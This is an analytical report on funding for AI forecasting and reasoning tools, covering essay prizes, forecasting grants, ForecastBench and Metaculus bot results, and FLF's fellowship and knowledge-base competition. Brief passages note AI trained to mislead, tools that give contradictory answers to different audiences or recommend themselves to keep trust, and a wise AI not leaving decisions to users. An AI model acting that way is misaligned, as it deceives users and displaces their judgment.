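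They are also more ambitious about how many people should do this work. They suggest that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) should focus on speeding up useful AI applications now, and that more than half might do so later. These figures also cover automated safety research and monitoring for new pathogens, so they aren't estimates of the share of people who should work on reasoning tools alone.

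Forethought later argued that once AI can do most of the software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly. Trust, data and ways to tell whether a tool tracks the truth will then be scarce. This weakens the case for funding prototypes, unless they teach something about users or win trust early, and strengthens the case for funding datasets and tests.

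### The same tools in the wrong hands

Anyone who learns which arguments change people's minds can use them for false conclusions as well as true ones. Finnveden proposes aiming for asymmetric persuasion, meaning AI that is much better at convincing people of truths than of falsehoods. As some evidence that this is possible, he cites a test known as Web of Lies, in which AI models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things. But that result applies to the models of the time, and a developer who wants to mislead people can train a model to do so.

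He also wants independent evaluators to check whether AIs give contradictory answers to different audiences, and whether people answer questions worse after talking to an AI about the subject. He suggests that laws might ban paying a developer to make its AI favor the payer. He thinks a ban on AI falsehoods is riskier because politicians could use it to push their own agendas.

Even honest reasoning tools can be misused. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), on strategic awareness, warns that forecasting and intelligence-gathering tools may help unsavory actors as much as society at large, or more. If forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the richest users will have the best forecasts and can use them to outmaneuver everyone else. Forethought argues that the tools should be widely available. Its best guess is that they would then do more good than harm, though it calls this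 a judgment call worth revisiting. Wide availability helps less than it seems to, because a government or hedge fund could still run a much stronger version than the basic one everyone has.

Coordination tools raise a similar problem. Confidential negotiation could help companies fix prices, AI developers collude against the public, or a small group plan a coup. Forethought replies that the rest of society could use the same tools to organize against such groups, and that builders should choose designs that favor defense. It admits that it doesn't yet know which designs those are, so the question still needs research.

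Forethought's two greatest worries about rapid progress could come true without anyone intending harm. Tools might steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing, or an undeserving tool might win the public's trust early and keep it by recommending itself. Forethought proposes tools that outsiders can inspect, built by organizations with no stake in engagement, profit or political influence. It suggests that organizations with good incentives but little money could test other people's tools instead of building their own. Some of the later funders require open code, which makes tools easier to inspect but also lets propagandists copy them.

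Tests can reveal bias in an AI tool, but people who distrust the tool may also distrust whoever tests it. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust the underlying models not to be subtly biased, the reply cited tests of an AI's "epistemic virtue". One such test swaps the parties or organizations in an otherwise identical question and checks whether the answer changes. The reader agreed that such tests were important, but predicted that half the people these projects hope to reach would see even a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other half would see it as right-wing. The reader therefore proposed building a new model with fully public training data.

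### The essay competition

In April 2024, Cotton-Barratt announced a competition for writing on how to automate wisdom and philosophy, by which he meant finding answers by thinking when nobody can observe them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, hosted it, with $25,000 in prizes and a deadline of July 14. The competition was an early and inexpensive test of whether money could produce useful ideas in this area. The judges included Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit and the researchers Bradford Saad, David Manley and Linh Chi Nguyen, who had backgrounds in philosophy or long-term AI risk.

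AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports 90 entries, only one of which was obviously written entirely by a language model. The organizers had planned a first prize of $10,000, but the judges agreed more about which four entries were best than about their order. So the top four shared $20,000, and ten runners-up received $500 each.

| Winner | Prize | Main idea |
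|---|---|---|
| Rudolf Laine | $7,000 | Much of wisdom is stored experience, not fresh calculation |
| Thane Ruthenis | $6,000 | Working definitions of philosophy and wisdom, as a step toward automating them |
| Chris Leong | $4,000 | A comparison of ways to train wise AI, and the case for a "wisdom explosion" |
| Gabriel Recchia | $3,000 | Datasets for skills such as spotting errors and misleading statements |

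Laine distinguished direct optimization, or searching through options on the spot, from amortized optimization, or applying what past effort has already taught. A chess player uses direct optimization to calculate ten moves ahead and amortized optimization to see at a glance that a position is bad. Laine classed much of wisdom as amortized optimization and expected AI-driven change to make it less important, though not to eliminate it. Manley objected that inherited habits can be foolish as well as wise, since people may copy a custom out of superstition and ideas often spread because they are catchy. He argued that understanding why a tradition deserves trust is what makes relying on it wise.

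Ruthenis defined philosophy as finding new ways to divide the world into parts that people can study separately, and wisdom as a higher-level sense of how one's usual rules of thumb will work out in reality. Nguyen and Saad found the essay thought-provoking but told readers to read it critically because it made many claims without arguing for them.

Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* suggested that AI labs should perhaps aim for growing wisdom rather than an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. His other essay compared four ways of training wise AI, including training it to imitate people whom a lab considers wise. Saad praised how carefully that essay weighed rival methods. Recchia's proposal was the plainest of the four and best fits the later advice to invest in data. Nguyen thought it promising but not very original.

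One runner-up, Oscar Delaney, argued against the competition's premise. He wrote that wise intuitions are hard to justify, so people must take them on faith, and that early advanced AI should instead give reasons humans can check. Manley largely agreed. He distinguished helping humans reason from making AIs wise, and thought the first was more likely to help with alignment. Another runner-up proposed a map of philosophical debates, which can improve human thinking without being wise itself. The distinction matters for these programs because a wise AI might not leave the decision to its user.

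The judges' verdict was mixed. Saad became more optimistic about narrow, practical projects but more convinced that grand theories of automated philosophy are extremely hard. Stuhlmüller wanted work that clarifies concepts, reasons soundly and connects to experiments or working systems, and he estimated that the average essay did 1 to 1.5 of these three things. Only a few entrants had built anything. One of them, Maximilian Noichl, used automated tools to map some of the philosophical literature on AI.

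There are some signs of later work. Leong announced a related project at AI Safety Camp, a research program, and Recchia's final essay linked to an effort to build datasets. Stuhlmüller said that good arguments about which kinds of reasoning to advance could influence Elicit's plans. This is a reasonable return for $25,000. It shows that people had ideas worth discussing, but there is no evidence here that any of those ideas improved a decision.

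### Nine projects in eight hours

A hackathon put more emphasis on building. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, held it with Elicit some time after Finnveden's August 2024 essay, which Manifund listed among the event's resources. Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues prepared a list of project ideas. According to Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, about 40 people took part, the judges assessed nine projects built in eight hours, and three winners shared $10,000. Manifund also reports that Stuhlmüller, in his opening speech, called the field important and tractable and warned that the next few years could become chaotic.

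## 2024 to 2025: Grants for forecasting with AI

While AI Impacts and Manifund were awarding prizes of a few thousand dollars, Open Philanthropy was spending millions on forecasting. It had funded forecasting projects since 2015, and its grantmakers often predicted how their own grants would turn out. In February 2024 it made forecasting a formal program. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) introduced the team of two. Tereick had worked on forecasts of existential risk, and Javier Prieto came from the AI governance team, which had previously handled forecasting grants.

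The program's main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. Tereick wanted to fund work that would either get decision-makers to use forecasting or give them accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly change their choices. He wrote that the team was still uncertain which type of project was most promising, and he didn't mention AI systems that forecast. Some readers doubted that forecasting deserved charitable money at all, and the dispute resumed when the fund closed in March 2026.

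### Most of the money went to human forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, received the most money. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records two grants totaling $10,080,000 over three years, awarded in February 2025. Good Ventures is the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The institute was to study how to forecast existential risks, estimate some of them, and look for early warning signs. Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast world events, received $2,750,000 in April 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*. It had already received grants of $5.5 million and $3 million for its platform.

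The grants for testing AI forecasters were much smaller, and they came from Open Philanthropy's program on risks from advanced AI rather than its forecasting program. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, got $606,600 in March 2024 to develop a free public test of how well language models forecast geopolitical events (Good Ventures, *FutureSearch*). The Forecasting Research Institute got $100,000 to work on a similar test with the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*). The source doesn't name the test, but the institute's public one is ForecastBench.

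The same AI program also funded forecasts about AI. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of experts who predict AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Tripwire Capability Evaluations* lists another grant, of $358,850 in October 2024, for defining and forecasting "tripwire" tests, whose results would warn that an AI system had reached a worrying level of ability.

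| What the money was for | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasting research and platforms | Forecasting Research Institute, $10,080,000 (two grants); Metaculus, $2,750,000 | $12,830,000 |
| Human forecasts about AI | Expert panel, $1,071,000; tripwire tests, $358,850 | $1,429,850 |
| Tests of AI forecasters | FutureSearch, $606,600; Forecasting Research Institute, $100,000 | $706,600 |

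These seven grants total about $15 million, of which less than 5% was specifically for testing AI forecasters and none was specifically for building them. The true share for AI was higher. The Forecasting Research Institute may spend some of its general support on ForecastBench, and Open Philanthropy also supported Mantic, a company that builds an AI forecaster. It gave Sage two grants of $550,000 for public explainers about AI and for forecasting software such as Fatebook, where people record their own predictions. But during these two years Open Philanthropy's forecasting money mostly supported human forecasters, and AI tools were a minor part of its forecasting work until its successor's call for proposals in 2025.

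The expert panel seems to have come out of an earlier call. Open Philanthropy's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems* built from language models closed in May 2024 after funding $2 million in grants, including a panel of this kind. Open Philanthropy issued the call because experts disagreed about what such systems would be able to do within a few years, and sensible policy depends on the answer. It suggested randomized trials of whether AI makes workers more productive, surveys and interviews about how people use it, and collections of real cases. It particularly wanted conditional forecasts, such as the likely economic effect of AI if a model reaches a certain score on a test. Few of these projects are reasoning tools, but the call funded evidence that human or AI forecasters could use.

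### ForecastBench

A language model tested on past events may have seen the answers in its training data, or a web search may return articles written after the question's date. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the platform's own studies and about 80 outside sources, gives this as a reason to doubt several claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters. In 2024, for example, Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their AI on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. Another researcher found that the result didn't hold on different questions. The AI had also scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, before the team applied a statistical correction to the AI's forecasts but not to the crowd's.

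ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Every night, a program collects questions from four prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and uses fixed templates to generate questions from five databases, including Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia and the conflict database ACLED. The Forecasting Research Institute scores the answers as the outcomes become known and waits 50 days before adding a new system to the main ranking.

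The comparison with superforecasters is less direct because they answered one set of questions in 2024 and AI systems now answer different ones, so the institute has to correct for the difficulty of the questions. *The copier line*, an analysis based on the benchmark's published code, explains how this works for market questions. A question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance of an event and the event happens, giving the market a squared error of 0.16. A system that forecast 80% has a squared error of 0.04, so its adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12, where lower is better. A system that copied the market price would score 0.

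On this measure the superforecasters averaged −0.0173, slightly better than the market, but on only 57 resolved market questions from 2024. Their overall score, the human standard that AI systems now have to meet, is a plain average of the market and database scores, so those 57 questions count for as much as the superforecasters' 521 database questions.

Some superforecasters raise other doubts in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. They complain that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where AI benefits more from access to data than from judgment. They also point out that several AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the point about luck is sound. The separate score for market questions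 partly answers the complaint about data.

### Metaculus' tournaments for bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has run a more direct comparison in which bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer the same questions at the same time. The series is now called FutureEval. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a main tournament every four months with $50,000 in prizes and a faster contest every two weeks with $1,000.

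In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. Metaculus then compared the Pros with a team of the ten best bots, using each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots by their results on the questions the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not make the team by getting lucky on the shared questions.

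Metaculus scores a yes-or-no forecast by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The head-to-head score is the bots' logarithm minus the Pros', multiplied by 100 and averaged over the questions, so a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20 corresponds to bots giving it about 57%, and a score of −1 to bots giving it a little over 69%.

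| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots did not narrow the gap with human forecasters over the first four seasons, which is puzzling because AI models improved a great deal in that time. Coefficient Giving suggested that the human forecasters may have been using the new models too, which is plausible. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, made participants' forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. This is some of the best evidence in the field that an AI tool can improve human judgment.

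The gap then almost closed. On December 1, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros were ahead by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Choosing the bots carefully also matters, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

With 99 questions in the spring, the plausible range for the true score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Either side could have a modest advantage within that range, so these results don't establish that bots and Pros are equally good. The range does exclude a score close to the −20 of a year earlier.

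### Level with superforecasters by mid-2026

ForecastBench, which uses a different method, produced similar results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), superforecasters outperformed every model, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By then AI had overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in about a year.

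AI systems matched superforecasters on database questions in May 2026. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, which means that a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would fall at least this far behind them by chance 41% of the time. The xAI and Google DeepMind systems had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16, so the case for their parity is weaker.

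The market questions are the more interesting part of the July results because they often concern one-off events that can't be resolved from a database. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had reported a "commanding lead" for superforecasters on these questions, 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above them on market questions. Superforecasters still ranked first overall, with 69.3 on the same scale.

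The institute planned to survey superforecasters again in the fall of 2026, which would remove the largest weakness in the comparison. There are similar signs in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people and bots. De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer cup on August 20. He works with Preseen, a company that makes one of these forecasters, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

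In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving predicted from the trend of accuracy against training compute that frontier models "might reach superforecaster-level performance before 2030", even without special training or software for forecasting. Specialized systems reached that level about three and a half years before 2030. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) put ordinary models about six months behind the specialized systems in November and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. The funder was therefore right about the direction but too cautious about the date. A linear extrapolation of ForecastBench's own results, made in October 2025, was more accurate, putting parity at November 2026 with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

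Coefficient Giving was asking for more accurate AI forecasters less than a year before companies produced them. A project of six months to two years could easily finish after companies had solved the same problem, which would make the grant less valuable.

### Better models and better software

It is unclear how much of this progress any grant could have caused, because the models themselves were also improving. Metaculus enters its own bots in the tournaments and gives them all nearly the same prompt it has used since 2024. Metaculus instructs each model to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "yes" and "no" before stating a probability. Since the bots share a prompt, differences between them come mostly from the underlying models. By this measure, Metaculus found that frontier models improve by about 0.9 points a month.

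The rest comes from scaffolding, the software around a model that organizes its work. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or old. Several models then make forecasts, and another model studies their reasoning and produces the final answer. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolding beat a plain version by 5 to 11 points per question. Since models improve by 0.9 points a month, that lead equals roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. Metaculus estimates about nine months.

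Scaffolding gives a system a temporary advantage that its developers have to keep renewing. Most of the long-run improvement comes from better models, which AI companies would have built anyway. In early 2025 scaffolding hardly mattered. Metaculus' simple bot with OpenAI's o1 model won the first tournament of that year, and its bot with o3 came second in the next. Scaffolding mattered more by spring 2026, when none of the simple bots reached the top ten.

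As far as anyone can tell, philanthropy has contributed little even to the gains from scaffolding. Open Philanthropy did support Mantic, which finished fourth among the bots that spring, but many competitors are companies or hobbyists. Among bot makers who answered a survey, development time had almost no correlation with scores. Some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build. A large grant for another accurate forecaster would be hard to justify on these numbers.

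The stronger argument for the grants is that they helped people measure progress. Open Philanthropy supported both Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute. Without their tests, most claims about AI forecasters would rest on companies' own reports or on past questions whose answers the AI may already have had access to. If the grants sped up AI in general, they most likely did so through these tests, because developers such as xAI and Google DeepMind now compete on them. The effect is probably small, since these companies already compete on many other tests.

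### Foresight's call for automated research and forecasting

Foresight Institute also made grants for AI forecasting, with smaller sums and a stronger emphasis on open source. Its call for automated research and forecasting accepts applications all year and reviews them every quarter. Foresight awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year across all its areas, and grants typically range from $10,000 to a little over $300,000. Foresight argues that people can't keep forecasts up to date for every important technology, let alone for how the technologies affect one another, but that AI systems could do this continuously.

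The call's topics include systems that continuously track AI capabilities, regulation and biosecurity risks, and forecasting tools with audit trails that institutions could use. They also include "past-casting" tools, which train and test a model only on historical data to measure how reliable its long-range forecasts are. This avoids waiting ten years to score a ten-year forecast, but answers can leak into the training data, so past-casting would need models whose training data actually stops at the chosen date.

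Foresight Institute lists two grantees in this area. Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus, who also writes up the results of its bot tournaments, is developing an open-source forecasting bot and research tools for other developers to build on. Lovkush Agarwal of the University of Cambridge aims to automate at least one part of AI safety research, such as generating ideas or writing code, and to find out what stops safety researchers from using AI tools. Foresight describes the aims of both projects but not their results. Metaculus publishes the code of its in-house bots, which may include some of Wilson's funded work.

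Foresight favors open source because it wants to keep forecasting tools from concentrating power in a few hands. Tournament results suggest this may be hard. Metaculus reported that an open-source bot won the spring 2025 contest. A year later, the best open-source bot finished 11th.

### Squiggle AI and tools that build models

Coefficient Giving also wanted tools that build forecasting models, because a decision-maker given only a probability of 35% can't see why it is 35% or what would change it. It cited Squiggle AI as an existing example. Squiggle AI uses a language model to write small programs in Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertain inputs.

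Suppose a newspaper wants to estimate the time a fact-checking tool would save. Its staff might check 20 to 50 claims a week, and the tool might save 10 to 40 minutes on each, with a 90% chance that each true value lies in its range. Multiplying the low ends gives 173 hours a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1,733, but both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. If the program instead treats each range as a spread of possible values (here, independent lognormal distributions) and combines them, the median is about 550 hours, with a 90% range of roughly 240 to 1,260.

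The newspaper can inspect this model and change it. An editor who thinks 40 minutes is absurd can enter 20 and see how the result changes. Coefficient Giving expected tools of this type to improve the relevance of forecasts more than their accuracy. But a language model can write a tidy program with poor assumptions, which will then give a precise range around the wrong answer. No benchmark like ForecastBench scores such programs, partly because many of the quantities they estimate never get a definite answer.

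### Who uses the forecasts

The program aimed to improve high-stakes decisions, but there is little evidence so far that it has. The best-documented user is the funder, Open Philanthropy. Tereick's team managed forecasting services for Open Philanthropy's staff, but it started before AI forecasters were good.

Researchers have begun to use the AI systems. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, compares experts' forecasts with those of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), and publishes the systems' reasoning. Traders may be further ahead. A startup founder told Alexander (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026) that the founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. If this is true, AI forecasts have improved trading decisions, but that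 use hardly needs charitable funding.

Price is no longer much of an obstacle to using forecasts. The most successful bot makers in Metaculus' fall 2025 survey spent about $1.40 per question, while Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He still finds it hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously. Coefficient Giving had warned in its call that a record of accuracy is often not enough to persuade decision-makers, and had asked for tools that explain their forecasts.

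The tests also leave out the questions that officials most need answered, which are usually about what will happen *if* the government adopts a policy. AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Even a good conditional forecast may mislead, because the conditions that lead a government to adopt a policy can also cause the outcome. The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

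People who work on AI safety are much easier to persuade than politicians, and Alexander thinks they would quickly use AI forecasts in policy and grantmaking. They most want to know how fast AI will advance, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible.

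## 2025: The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship

In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) paid individuals to start new projects, whereas Open Philanthropy gave most of its forecasting money to existing organizations. FLF staff believed that AI tools could greatly improve how people understand complex situations and act together, but that many people had "not yet had the space to take these prospects seriously". FLF's Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning gave fellows 12 weeks to do so, from July 14 to October 3.

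### Part research fellowship, part startup incubator

FLF placed its program between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows would explore what AI might usefully do, discuss it with one another and with experts, and then write roadmaps and build prototypes. At the end, FLF would invite them to present their work to others in the field and to potential funders, including FLF itself. FLF said it might support some projects for longer or help fellows launch new organizations.

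This design suits an area where nobody yet knows which products are worth building, because a fellow can drop a bad idea early and try another. But a short program that ends with a presentation to funders rewards fellows for having a working demonstration, which takes less time than finding out whether a tool makes its users' judgments more accurate. FLF's announcement included no user-testing target like OpenAI's earlier requirement that teams try their prototypes on at least 500 people within 14 weeks.

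The Future of Life Foundation's job posting, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited applications from professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers anywhere in the world. It described the work as hybrid, with the option of using a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Applications closed on June 9, five weeks before the fellowship began.

The stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 were equivalent to annual pay of about $108,000 to $217,000. FLF did not announce a total, but the cohort reportedly had about 30 fellows working on 25 projects. That would put total stipends at an estimated $750,000 to $1.5 million, or $30,000 to $60,000 per project, excluding the office, staff time and any later support. By this estimate, FLF spent about as much on stipends as OpenAI had spent on grants to ten teams, but spread the money over more than twice as many projects.

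### "Decisive in averting existential risk"

FLF told applicants that the fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk". It feared that high stakes and rapid change would leave leaders disoriented, mistaken about their situation or unable to coordinate, and that they would then steer the world into a sudden or gradual catastrophe. AI tools might help everyone follow events, make decisions they would endorse and act together. FLF hoped this would defuse races, stop "narrowly-interested cliques" from exploiting less coordinated groups, and prevent catastrophic errors of judgment.

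The link is most direct for errors of judgment. If a minister is about to approve a dangerous AI system because of a misleading safety report, a tool that exposes the flaw could change the decision. Rival companies in a race instead need a tool that helps them reach an agreement and check that everyone is keeping it.

FLF's point about cliques depends on group size. Ten people who want to seize an advantage can coordinate by talking to one another, but the millions who would lose by it usually can't. Software that makes organizing easier therefore has more to offer the larger group. But while a clique needs just ten users, the larger group benefits only if a large number of people adopt the software.

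FLF argued that clear thinking and coordination matter whether AI takes off gradually or suddenly. They do, but tools to support them are much less likely to be ready in time if AI advances quickly. A fellow who had a prototype in October 2025 still had to make it reliable, find users and earn their trust. If the dangerous period comes within two or three years, most projects that start this way will be too late to matter much, and the case for the fellowship will depend on a few that grow unusually fast.

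FLF used the strong phrase "could be decisive" to recruit people, without putting a probability on it. Two of its staff, Goldhaber and Sourbut, later made a more modest claim in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*. They asked whether the infrastructure they proposed would change or save the world on its own, and answered "Of course not". They thought people would also need will, creativity and the means to coordinate on a large enough scale. They were writing in a personal capacity and about one kind of tool, but their claim is more believable than FLF's.

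### General tools for an AI problem

FLF defined the fellowship's area by what the tools do, "coordination and epistemics", rather than by subject. Fact-checking and forecasting fall mainly under epistemics, and negotiation and group decisions mainly under coordination. A project could qualify without concerning AI risk, although FLF said it wanted tools that would help with AI's future, "especially the many hazards".

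Vaughn Tan, one of the fellows, argues in *Designing AI tools that support critical thinking* that ordinary chatbots give the impression that they can do what he calls meaningmaking, which is deciding what matters and what to pursue. He thinks AI models can't do this, so an interface should clearly separate the parts of a task that people must do themselves from the parts a machine can help with. He first tried the idea with a structured paper worksheet that prompted first-year undergraduates to keep refining their own arguments. He then looked for schools and universities to pilot an AI version.

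Students might well benefit from this. To influence decisions about advanced AI, though, a tool for first-year students' essays would also have to work for experienced adults, and some of those adults would have to hold important positions and choose to use it. A tool designed for officials who oversee AI companies could influence those decisions more directly, though it would have fewer potential users and probably less commercial appeal. FLF's rationale covers both kinds of project, so it gives little guidance on choosing between them.

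### After October 2025

In February 2026, a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether FLF planned more fellowships or would concentrate on the 2025 projects. The answer was that FLF was considering more fellowships but was uncertain, and that fellows or others were pursuing several of the 2025 projects further, "in several cases with FLF's support". FLF's continued support is a modest sign of quality, since it had watched these projects for 12 weeks and could have dropped them. It is not independent evidence, because FLF had also chosen them.

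FLF's staff also developed their own ideas. Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page lists Oliver Sourbut of FLF as a co-author of design sketches published in February and April 2026, including those on strategic awareness and coordination. He and his colleague Ben Goldhaber had also recently focused their work at FLF on a "full epistemic stack", their term for all the technology people need to gather, connect and judge information.

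### The epistemic stack

If a news article reports that eggs are bad for the heart, a careful reader would want to know which study the article relies on, how the researchers ran it, whether other studies disagree and whether anyone has answered the criticisms. Finding all this can take hours, and the next reader has to start again. Goldhaber and Sourbut want software to do most of the searching and to store the results where other people and programs can reuse them.

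They divide the work into layers. The first, ingestion, collects observations and documents, and notes where they came from. In the example, it would store the egg studies with their authors, data and methods. When the stakes are higher, the record might include stronger guarantees, such as a cryptographic signature that proves who produced a document.

The next layer, structure, records how the pieces are connected. Part of it traces each claim back through the reasoning and evidence behind it. This is hard to do by hand even in science, where an author may cite a whole book to support one sentence. Another part tracks who has challenged the claim, what the replies were and whether new evidence has changed anything. Goldhaber and Sourbut think this would make the record hard to manipulate, because a critic who attacks a study or argument adds an entry to the record but leaves the original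 in place for others to read.

The last layer, assessment, helps a particular person decide what to believe. Goldhaber and Sourbut would leave questions of trust to this layer. The shared record would show who claimed what and on what grounds, and each person's software would determine how much weight to give each source. They believe some earlier tools failed to spread because users had to assign explicit probabilities or follow rigid rules.

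This partly addresses the worry that people on both sides of politics will distrust an AI fact-checker. People who trust different newspapers could use the same record, and they may find it easier to agree on what the arguments are than on who is right. But Goldhaber and Sourbut concede that bias can return whenever someone summarizes the record. People can also deliberately add false or misleading entries to an open record. One remedy Goldhaber and Sourbut suggest is for several institutions, similar to public libraries, to each maintain their own version, with outsiders able to endorse or criticize the entries.

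They expect chatbots, encyclopedias, web browsers and systems like Community Notes to draw on the layers, and few people to consult the layers directly. They still say distribution and uptake are plausibly the biggest challenge, and that they have a long list of overambitious projects of this kind that achieved very few of their aims.

Readers of *A Full Epistemic Stack*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, raised the same point. One predicted that the great majority of people would keep scrolling through TikTok and outrage on X even if a more wholesome network existed. The reply agreed that distribution was the main difficulty, and suggested that feeds could learn from what people endorse on reflection instead of what they click on. Another reader warned that a lot of money goes into influencing public opinion, and that political interests had usually captured earlier projects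 that seemed to be about improving reasoning. Goldhaber and Sourbut's design has no central owner, which makes capture harder, but a rich interest group could still pay for thousands of entries.

### Lab leaks, black holes and eggs

On June 4, 2026, FLF offered money for parts of such a system. Sourbut and Jacobson invited people to use AI to build reliable knowledge bases and to show how their methods worked on three test cases. They wanted results that other people could easily check, correct and combine with their own work, which is rarely possible with the long reports that AI research assistants already write for individual users.

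The first case is the origin of COVID-19, a bitter dispute with an unusually good public record. In early 2024 two people debated it for 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both judges ruled decisively that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people. Yet six independent Bayesian analyses of the same evidence produced answers that spanned 23 orders of magnitude.

Gaps this large can arise from ordinary disagreements. In a Bayesian analysis, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a factor that reflects how strongly the evidence favors it. If two analysts choose factors that differ 14-fold on each of 20 pieces, always in the same direction, their final odds differ by a factor of 14²⁰, or about 10²³. A reader who sees only the final odds can't tell where the analysts disagree. A good knowledge base would show all 20 steps, so the reader could find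 and check the ones that matter most.

It might also make such debates fairer. Rootclaim, whose founder lost, thinks the loss was partly due to a format that favored the debater who had memorized more about the subject. That advantage would shrink if both sides and the judges could look everything up in a shared, organized record.

The second case is whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Scientists consider the question settled, so the task is to show what their confidence depends on and which steps are the most speculative. The third is whether eggs are healthy, a question so vague that an investigator first has to work out what to ask, such as for whom and in what quantity. Judges would also try the methods on other difficult cases, which makes it harder to win with a method that works only on the listed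 ones.

Sourbut and Jacobson preferred to award a few large prizes from the pool of about $200,000 rather than many small ones, and were willing to enlarge the pool if they received enough strong entries. The pool could fund four prizes at the maximum of $50,000 or 40 at the minimum of $5,000. They estimated a 75% chance that the winner of a $50,000 prize would be offered further funded work, so the competition was also a way to find people to fund.

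Entrants had until July 19 to submit, and those who sent a plan by June 21 could learn whether it seemed on track for a prize. The schedule was tight for people with other jobs. One reader who was thinking of taking time off to enter replied that July 19 was too soon.

FLF itself was a likely user of the competition's results. It hoped to use the winning methods to set its own strategy, and said that great work could therefore "move millions of dollars per year". A funder that is ready to act on a tool's results solves part of the uptake problem. It can also see whether the tool changes its decisions, though it would be harder to tell whether the new decisions were better.

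### From better knowledge bases to safer AI

None of the three test cases concerns AI. Goldhaber, who had left FLF by the time of the competition, connected good reasoning tools to AI risk more directly. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (Goldhaber, 2026) describes powerful but not superhuman AI advisers that simulate policies and tell decision-makers across society what is likely to happen. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is a likely outcome, advisers with sound judgment should notice and warn against it, and people who have good reason to trust them could coordinate in response.

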